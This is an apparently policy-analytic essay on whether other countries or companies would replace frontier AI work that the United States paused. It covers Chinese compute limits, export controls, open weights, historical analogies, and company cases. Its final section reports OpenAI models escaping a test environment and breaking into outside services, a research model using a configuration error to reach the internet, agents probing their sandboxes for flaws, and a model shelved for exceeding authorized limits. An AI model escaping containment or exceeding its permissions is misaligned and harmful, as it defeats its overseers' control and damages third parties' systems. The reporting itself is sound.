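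Within days, people at the affected companies were predicting delays, according to a Reuters report in the Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot had released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and an insider said capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

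This is fairly good evidence that compute limits how many large models Chinese companies can build, but most of it is a forecast by anonymous insiders. Zhipu was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. Moonshot's estimate applies only if BIS refuses every license. The companies can also partly make up for limited compute by improving existing models. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models about three times as large. The number of releases may therefore fall by less than the number of new large models.

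Moonshot had few chips to spare even before the rule. In July it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve its existing ones, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. It could not have trained extra models to replace American ones without cutting its service further.

### Money, electricity and researchers

Chinese companies also have much less money. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because most of them give their best models away. The Chinese government could provide more, and it has put close to $100 billion into its national chip fund, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025).

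But even a well-funded developer can't buy chips if no one is allowed to sell them. When the Chinese lab Moonshot tried to rent at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, one proposal would have required it to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026). The operators and their lenders wanted protection in case the US government banned such deals. None of the sources knew of a completed contract.

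Electricity is the input China has in greatest supply. China can power new data centers more easily than the United States can, but that advantage helps little without chips. If Chinese chipmakers solve their production problems in the 2030s, the advantage could matter a great deal.

China also has plenty of researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees there, and more of them are staying, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Futures Project doubts that this talent can make up for China's shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI progress, making the research workforce 1,000 times as large and every member as good as the best humans speeds up progress only 25-fold. By that estimate, the two- to fourfold talent advantage China might eventually have would hardly matter. The estimate comes from a model rather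 than an experiment, but it is consistent with OpenAI's spending, which is six times as high on compute as on staff.

### Where the chips would go

An American slowdown could still help China if it freed up resources that American companies now use. Economists call this leakage and have measured it in climate policy, where factories may move abroad when one country limits emissions.

Under pacing, few chips might become available. American companies would train less but could use the same chips to serve customers, whose demand is high. Amazon says it won't have enough compute to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that when xAI moved its own training elsewhere, it leased a data center with more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic, another American developer.

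That demand might not last. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, had cut its short-term rental prices for Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. Anthropic might also let a lease on about 50,000 H200s lapse, and SpaceX was already offering them to others. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) adds that another research firm, New Street Research, thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what large ones already paid. A long pause would probably push prices down much further, so buyers in other countries could rent chips for less.

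With export controls in place, Chinese companies could not easily be among those buyers. Malaysia is a small test of this. After the rental rule cut off Chinese customers, analysts expected Malaysia's data centers to turn to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the region now has more capacity than it can use. Chinese customers were eager to rent the spare chips, but the rule prevented them from doing so.

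The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits a chip's shipments to China to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, so China's allowance would shrink if a slowdown led American companies to buy fewer H200s. Sellers must also show that exports to China don't take factory capacity away from American customers, which would be easier during a slowdown because more of that capacity would be free.

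Unused factory capacity could be a larger risk than unused chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, might look for other customers if American orders fell. By 2024 it had already made about three million chip dies (the individual pieces cut from a wafer) for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. RAND estimates that these dies gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, far more than smugglers are thought to have moved. The November rule requires a license for a factory to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved their designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

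### Where researchers, customers and companies would go

Chip controls don't stop researchers from taking jobs abroad. Researchers in the United States on employer-sponsored visas might have to leave if they lost their jobs and couldn't find another sponsor, and Chinese labs would gain from hiring them. Most of the researchers in Qian's figures stayed in America, but that was during a boom, and a pause that closed research teams could lead them to leave. A slowdown that moved people into safety research would give them less reason to go.

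Customers can switch more easily than researchers can move. Chan reports that Chinese models already lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If American companies kept selling their existing models, customers would have little reason to leave until Chinese ones were clearly better or cheaper. Those who left might not help Chinese developers much at first. A customer who downloads a free model pays its developer nothing, and one who pays Moonshot to run Kimi uses chips that Moonshot could have used for training. Over several years, though, revenue from paying customers could fund more systems.

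Investors could move money that American labs no longer used to Chinese labs, but this would mostly raise the price of scarce chips until Chinese factories could make more.

American companies could also move their work abroad. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian bank, think Malaysia could benefit if large American cloud companies face restrictions on building at home. The November rule exempts qualifying American companies from the new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. A company that also moved its headquarters would lose that exemption and could need a US license for its chips. It could move its models more easily, because the same rule removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced but the Trump administration had never enforced. A slowdown that applied only to data centers in the United States would therefore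 allow much more development to continue abroad than one that applied to American companies wherever they operate.

### If Washington dropped the export controls

Without export controls, a slowdown could let American compute move to China. If the US had nine units of compute for every Chinese unit, and a tenth of the American total moved to China, China's compute would nearly double, from 1 to 1.9 units, while America's would fall only from 9 to 8.1. The ratio would drop from 9 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1. IFP's estimate treats each doubling of the ratio as worth about 3.25 months, so the US lead would shrink by about three and a half months.

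The Chinese government might not let all those chips in. It has blocked H200 imports at the border, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. But it could reverse that policy if it saw a chance to overtake American developers.

The controls may not last, partly because a court might find that BIS has exceeded its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, which the House passed in January 2026 and the Senate never voted on. China's foreign ministry has promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to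 advanced SI chips*. A slowdown that reduced chipmakers' American sales would also give them a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell to China.

### Developers outside the United States and China

JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". By RAND's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have only 11% of the world's compute. The companies that Tom's Hardware names ahead of the best Chinese model in Artificial Analysis's late-November ranking are all American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

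Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European candidate. It said in December 2025 that it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips. That is about 3% of the 100,000 chips in xAI's Memphis cluster. It is also well under half the number of newer chips that Moonshot tried to rent in Europe, mainly to serve Moonshot's users. The figure is a year old, and Mistral may have grown a good deal since. The November rule did not add license requirements for France, so Mistral could buy chips freed up by an American slowdown. But it would also need many times more money to replace a leading American lab.

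Gulf states have the money and energy for large AI clusters. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt AI campus and, under a 2025 agreement, was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. One year's imports would be enough for a cluster as large as the largest that CSIS thought China might match. CNAS warned that, without safeguards, countries like these could build more compute than the United States. But the chips are American, and the November rule requires a license to send them to the UAE unless every party involved is preapproved. Washington could therefore choose to stop the Gulf from replacing American systems.

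Other Asian countries are further from being able to build advanced AI systems. Malaysia has many data centers, but they mostly serve foreign companies. Some developers in Japan build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek instead of training their own from scratch. For the replacement rate to be close to 1, China would therefore have to build almost all of the replacement systems, at least for the next few years.

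### How open weights add controllers

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one takes very few. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, according to World Journal's *月之暗面傳繞道歐洲 使用Nvidia晶片*. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, its weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes and fit in the memory of five Nvidia Rubin chips or ten Huawei Ascend 950DTs. Serving many users quickly takes more chips, but a university, a mid-sized company or a criminal group with rented servers could run its own copy.

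Each of them then decides what its copy does. They can remove its safeguards, and they can train it further for their own purposes, which takes far less compute than building it did. Moonshot can't switch the copies off or recall the weights. Thousands of different parties may therefore control systems that came from one training run.

Even more people can run smaller open models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B can run on a personal computer, but it scores only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fewer people can afford to run the more capable open models, though that number grows steadily as chips get cheaper.

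A US slowdown could therefore reduce the number of frontier systems while increasing the number of people who control one. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies caught up, the best models might be free to download, even if China built no more than it would have anyway. But Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models. Alibaba has not released the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model, and a company that took the lead would have more to lose by giving its best model away.

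## What happened when one country gave up an earlier technology?

China's shortage of chips suggests that the replacement rate for frontier AI would be low, but that is a forecast. The outcome is already known for some earlier technologies. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, gave up its supersonic airliner in 1971 and limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and each time other countries carried on. Climate economists also estimate a measure very similar to the replacement rate for when some countries cut their emissions and others don't.

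### Stem cell research after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. A group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and the work was controversial because it destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay only for research on cell lines that already existed. Most of those lines had little medical value because mouse cells had contaminated them. Researchers could still use private or state money for new lines, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

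Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for authors in the United States and authors abroad. They then did the same for a set of papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. RNAi was also an American breakthrough of 1998, it had spread abroad at a similar rate, and no policy restricted it. It therefore indicates what would have happened to the American position in stem cells without the policy. In simplified form, the comparison is

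effect = (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for stem cells) ÷ (change in the same ratio for RNAi) − 1.

By this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was too small to detect. Some of the 2001 drop probably came from uncertainty about what the new president would do, since he did not announce the policy until August.

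Much of the recovery came from American researchers who found other ways to do the same work. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers Americans wrote with foreign partners fell behind only in 2001.

The study provides less evidence on whether other countries filled the gap. The ratio of American to foreign output falls whether Americans do less or foreigners do more, and Furman and colleagues say they cannot identify the policy's effect on any individual foreign country. Their regression does offer a rough clue, since stem cell output did not change significantly relative to RNAi, apart from the American shortfall. Furman and colleagues describe this as a worldwide result, but because the regression has a separate term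 for the United States, it mainly reflects authors abroad. That would fit a replacement rate near zero, though an estimate based on 16 papers could easily miss a moderate response.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) disagree that the United States lost much. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, they counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total.

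| Authors' country | Share of stem cell papers | Share of RNAi papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive stem cell rules | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive stem cell rules | 11% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 stem cell papers in the first five years, so a slump in those years hardly affects the total for the decade. Moon and Cho's *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2014) likewise found that the American share of stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–08, while the American share of RNAi papers fell from 47% to 34%. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012), Löser, Kobold and colleagues also found that the American contribution stayed high, but noted that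 researchers still disagreed about how to measure the policy's effect.

The table also suggests that the permissive countries gained share at the expense of restrictive countries such as Germany and Japan. The permissive countries' share was 17 points higher in stem cells than in RNAi, and the restrictive countries' share was 14 points lower. Several of the restrictive countries had banned some or all of the research, whereas the United States had only stopped funding part of it. Shares alone can't show whether the permissive countries did extra work because others had stopped or did what they would have done anyway.

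The clearest sign of replacement is in the creation of new cell lines, the work that the Bush policy targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho's finding that the American share of this work fell after 2001 while permissive countries put more effort into it. They also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field said that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. The replacement rate was therefore probably above zero for new cell lines, but work on creating them accounted for less than a tenth of stem cell papers.

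American AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a limit on federal funding would barely slow them. A law that applied to every developer would be more like the German and Japanese restrictions, which researchers could not avoid by finding a donor.

### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy started a government program to build an American supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France had just announced theirs, Concorde. The Soviet Union was building one too, the Tu-144. According to Horwitch, the head of the US aviation agency told Kennedy that a successful Concorde would force the country to "relinquish world civil transport leadership" and lose over 50,000 jobs. Similar arguments appear in AI policy debates in 2026.

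Boeing won the American contract, but the design grew heavier and more expensive, and people objected to the noise. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that the United States would lose its world lead in building airliners within ten years, but it still held the lead after that time.

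When the United States cancelled its supersonic airliner, airlines had reserved 115 of the American planes and 74 Concordes. Concorde's makers built only 20 planes, 14 of which went into airline service, although its orders should have grown if others were replacing what the United States gave up. The Soviet Union built 16 Tu-144s and flew passengers on them for less than a year. Both foreign programs had begun well before the American cancellation, and nothing suggests that it led anyone to build an extra plane.

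The replacement rate may even have been negative, because airlines had wanted supersonic planes partly to keep up with one another. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in early 1973. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* noted that Japan Air Lines, which held three options, would no longer need Concordes to compete with them across the Pacific. If the whole drop from 74 reservations to 14 planes in service were due to the American withdrawal, the replacement rate would be −60/115, or about −0.5. That overstates the effect a good deal, because Concorde had also become much more expensive. The article reported that its price had risen from a target of about $20 million in 1963 to $46 million, while a much larger Boeing 747 cost $25 million.

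The United States also reduced the number of supersonic planes by banning civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the ban on March 27, 1973, and it took effect on April 27. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic to New York or Washington, but it had to slow down before its sonic boom reached the coast, and it could not offer a fast flight from New York to Los Angeles. Its makers needed at least 150 sales to break even, and few were possible without long routes over land.

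AFP (1973) reported that Pan Am and TWA had already given up their options in early February, so the ban probably didn't put them off. But AFP also reported that people had long expected the ban, so the airlines may have taken it into account. The rise in oil prices later that year would have hurt Concorde anyway. The ban did lower the value of any supersonic plane built afterward, in any country. More than fifty years later, the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the strength of sonic booms at ground level. The public comment period closed in August 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

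This case is questionable evidence of low replacement, because the American plane might have sold as badly as Concorde did. The FAA had once forecast a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but if airlines would have bought only a handful of the American planes, Congress left little for others to replace. Frontier AI models already have hundreds of millions of users, so a government that stopped their development would leave demand for others to meet.

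### Biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited the program to defensive research. By 1973 the military had destroyed its stocks. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so the country gave up little. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that the United States would not benefit from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

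The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organization, and by the 1980s the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

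This looks like the strongest case for the view that a country that gives up a technology only leaves it to its rival. The Soviet program grew far larger than the American one had been, so if it grew *because* the Americans stopped, the replacement rate was well above 1.

It seems unlikely, though, that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program because the United States had given up its own. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s its scientists were urging the leadership to catch up with the West in molecular biology. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans still had a secret program. If they believed that, they could not have been trying to fill a gap the Americans had left. On Alibek's account, the Soviet Union would have expanded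 its program either way, and the replacement rate was close to zero. Soviet leaders who believed Nixon had ended the American program might still have seen a chance to get ahead.

The American renunciation didn't lead the Soviet Union to show restraint either. The convention may have discouraged other countries, since most governments joined it and the few that later started programs, such as Iraq, did so in secret. But the American decision left the world with one very large program, run by the United States' main rival, which is the outcome opponents of an AI slowdown fear most.

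### Carbon leakage

When a group of countries makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, emissions elsewhere may rise. Economists measure this with the leakage ratio, which Quirion (2019) defines as the change in the rest of the world's emissions divided by the change in the group's emissions, each compared with a scenario without the policy. This is the same calculation as the replacement rate if the group's reduction is counted as a positive number.

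Branger and Quirion's 2014 meta-analysis, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined the results of 25 studies. The studies typically estimated that for every 100 tons of carbon dioxide saved by the countries cutting emissions, other countries would emit 5 to 25 tons more, with an average of 14. If AI worked the same way and the United States gave up 25 models, other countries would build between one and six extra.

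Leakage happens in two main ways. First, production moves. A steelworks that has to pay for its emissions loses business to one in a country with laxer rules. *Climate Policy and the Carbon Haven Effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) calls such a country a "carbon haven". Second, fuel gets cheaper. Countries that cut their emissions buy less coal and oil, so the world price falls and other countries can afford to burn more.

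Governments can reduce the first kind with a border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Branger and Quirion estimate that this lowers the leakage ratio by 6 percentage points, all else being equal. Fuel prices still fall, so some leakage remains. They also find that leakage shrinks as more countries join, because production has fewer places to move.

Chips are to AI what fuel is to carbon emissions. Export controls limit who can buy chips, whereas no climate policy has tried to stop other countries from buying oil, which is a reason to expect less leakage in AI than in carbon, at least while the controls last. The United States also has most of the world's AI compute, so even acting alone it resembles a large climate coalition more than a small one.

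Most of these percentages are forecasts from models of the world economy. Studies of the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, have mostly found little leakage, though the EU gave exposed industries many of their permits free. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a newer meta-analysis of both forecasts and later evidence, notes that leakage can be negative as well as positive, and that it may take a short or a long time to appear. A study that covers only a few years could miss companies' later decisions to build factories elsewhere.

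The climate responds to total emissions, so a policy with 14% leakage still achieves 86% of its direct effect. The date when AI reaches a dangerous capability doesn't depend on a total in this way, so even an accurate leakage ratio would be little help in estimating that date.

### What raised or lowered replacement

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average. It is also easy to choose cases that support a conclusion when we already know that Concorde lost money and the Soviet Union cheated. Other examples would look different. After the United States began in 1999 to control exports of commercial satellites as strictly as weapons, European manufacturers won customers by offering satellites without American parts. The cases are more useful for identifying what affected replacement than for predicting how much would occur.

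| Condition | Replacement is higher when | Replacement is lower when | Effect for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small teams can do the work (stem cells) | Each project costs billions (airliners) | Lowers it |
| Dependence on the leader | Rivals have their own expertise (Soviet weapons) | Rivals learn mainly from the leader | Lowers it for now |
| Secrecy | Rivals can hide the work (Soviet weapons) | Everyone can see it (airliners) | Mixed |
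| Military value | Governments pay whether or not it sells (Soviet weapons) | Builders need paying customers (airliners) | Raises it |
| Access to the leader's market | Builders can do without it (Soviet weapons) | They need it to cover their costs (Concorde) | Mixed |
| What the restriction covers | Only one source of money (stem cells) | The activity itself (stem cell bans) | Depends on the law |

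High cost does not always stop a rival. Britain and France spent at least $3.5 billion on Concorde, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, although almost no airline wanted it. National pride and an agreement that neither government could easily leave kept the project going. The Chinese government might likewise pay for AI models that make no commercial sense. But money alone would not end China's chip shortage, and neither Concorde nor the Tu-144 faced a comparable shortage.

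No follower in these cases depended on the leader as much as some Chinese labs seem to depend on American models. Invention & Technology reports that an agent apparently obtained a full set of Concorde's blueprints for the Soviet Union, whose Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde did. But the Soviet engineers were copying the British and French, so they lost nothing when the United States cancelled its program. Foreign stem cell researchers built on American discoveries, but those had already been published when the policy began. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how much Chinese developers would slow down if they had less to learn from.

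Large AI data centers are harder to hide than biological weapons laboratories. Biopreparat's institutes looked like ordinary laboratories, whereas a cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space. But a satellite can't show what the chips are doing, so a company could secretly train a dangerous model in a data center that everyone knows about. A government that slowed down could therefore probably tell whether a rival had the capacity to replace the systems it had given up, but not whether the rival was doing so.

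Frontier AI is closer to biological weapons than to airliners in military value. Models that can find security flaws or help plan operations are useful to an army even if nobody buys them. Unlike biological weapons, they are also useful to ordinary companies, so Chinese developers have both military and commercial reasons to continue, and two sources of money. A government that believes its security is at stake may also pay for domestic chip production over many years, so a low replacement rate in 2027 could become much higher in the 2030s.

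The United States could try to use its market as it did in 1973, when the FAA's rule applied to any civilian aircraft, whoever built it. It could refuse entry to AI systems above some level of capability, including foreign ones. This would cost Chinese companies some revenue, but they have a large market at home, which Concorde's makers did not. The FAA could also keep foreign planes out of American skies, whereas anyone can download a free model from a server in another country. Banning American businesses from using such models would be easier to enforce than banning possession, but it would reduce the developers' earnings more than their ability to build advanced systems.

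## When one AI company steps back, do others take its place?

Companies have stepped back from AI work more often than countries have, so their record is the closest we have to direct evidence on whether others take over. It probably overstates how easily one country could replace another, because American AI companies use the same chip suppliers and compete for the same researchers and customers. When one gives something up, a competitor can take over the customer, the staff or even the data center without an export license. A Chinese company would have far more trouble getting the chips.

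The companies also gave up different things. Google and Anthropic refused certain military work, while OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a release. Of these, only a pause in training directly reduces the number of frontier systems.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the machine learning. After the press revealed this in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

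That gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers, and it found several. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. Anduril, a new defense company, joined the project, and Microsoft and Amazon worked on it as subcontractors. Maven later grew into a much larger system that combines data from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for that system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

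Other companies therefore replaced Google's contribution more or less completely. The Pentagon wanted the system whoever built it, so Maven's growth doesn't mean that the replacement rate was above 1. Few companies in 2018 were as good as Google at recognizing objects in images, so its exit may have delayed the work or made the early versions worse. There is no good public estimate of the delay.

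Google's restraint didn't last. In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. In December 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by May 2026 Google was one of eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Google's managers may have concluded that refusing military work only gave business to competitors,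 though they did not give that as a reason.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted to keep its military work and set the terms for it. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Military and intelligence agencies used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In early 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models.

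In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to give up two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential but that current models were too unreliable for them.

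According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused to remove the safeguards but offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider, so he evidently knew that another company could take Anthropic's place.

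On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists as prohibited the two uses that Anthropic had refused, along with high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limit on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models, which run only in the cloud under its own safeguards and not on the weapons themselves. OpenAI says this makes its terms stricter than Anthropic's original contract.

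The first version of the surveillance clause also relied on existing law, so it did not clearly cover the purchased records that worried Amodei. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, had said OpenAI and xAI accepted the same compromise Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If he was right, the offer Anthropic rejected probably lacked this addition, and a few days later OpenAI got part of what Anthropic had wanted.

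The Pentagon thus had a new supplier within a day, but not every later supplier replaced Anthropic. xAI had signed its deal for classified systems before OpenAI, and the Pentagon had been buying from several AI companies since 2025. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, so it might have signed later in 2026 even if Anthropic had kept its contract.

It is less clear whether another company took Anthropic's place for the two uses it refused, mass domestic surveillance and running fully autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's safeguards work as the company describes, the Pentagon can't use OpenAI's models for either purpose. Anthropic's refusal would then have changed the Pentagon's supplier without making these uses possible. Another supplier with looser terms could still allow them.

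Replacing Claude also took longer than signing a new contract. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that cites CNBC. On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader description of the dispute than Amodei's two exceptions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials pointed out that the Pentagon remains interested in Claude Mythos because it can find security flaws. Competitors can't fully replace Mythos if their models lack this ability.

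The designation was still in force in late November. Anthropic had received the formal letter on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so there were two court cases. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one of them and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on September 25, by a vote of two to one.

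*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government needed to win only once, because contractors that rely on Claude now face legal risk either way. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on November 18. Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

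Anthropic's loss of the Pentagon contract did not lead to fewer frontier models. The company kept building Claude, and Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. OpenAI, xAI and Google supplied the Pentagon with models they were already developing for other customers.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. On August 18, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical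 capabilities* (2026). Much of the work with Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the public until October 23.

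During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The main events came close together. The release dates below are from reports by 9to5Mac, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google.

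| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Announces the two-week pause | |
| August 28 | Restarts its largest training run | |
| September 1 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra | |
| About September 20 | Pauses training of its most capable models | |
| September 22 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | News that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
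| September 30 | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 1 | Resumes training | |

Anthropic and Google launched strong new models in September while OpenAI was held up, but they must have begun work on them well before OpenAI's first pause. The launches in the table are therefore not evidence that rivals took OpenAI's place. A training run alone takes perhaps three months by Epoch AI's estimate, so a rival that started a new model on August 18 would have finished training it in mid-November and would still have had to test it. OpenAI itself released Astra a little over two weeks after announcing that pause, so a release date is a poor guide to whether a company was training models in the weeks before it.

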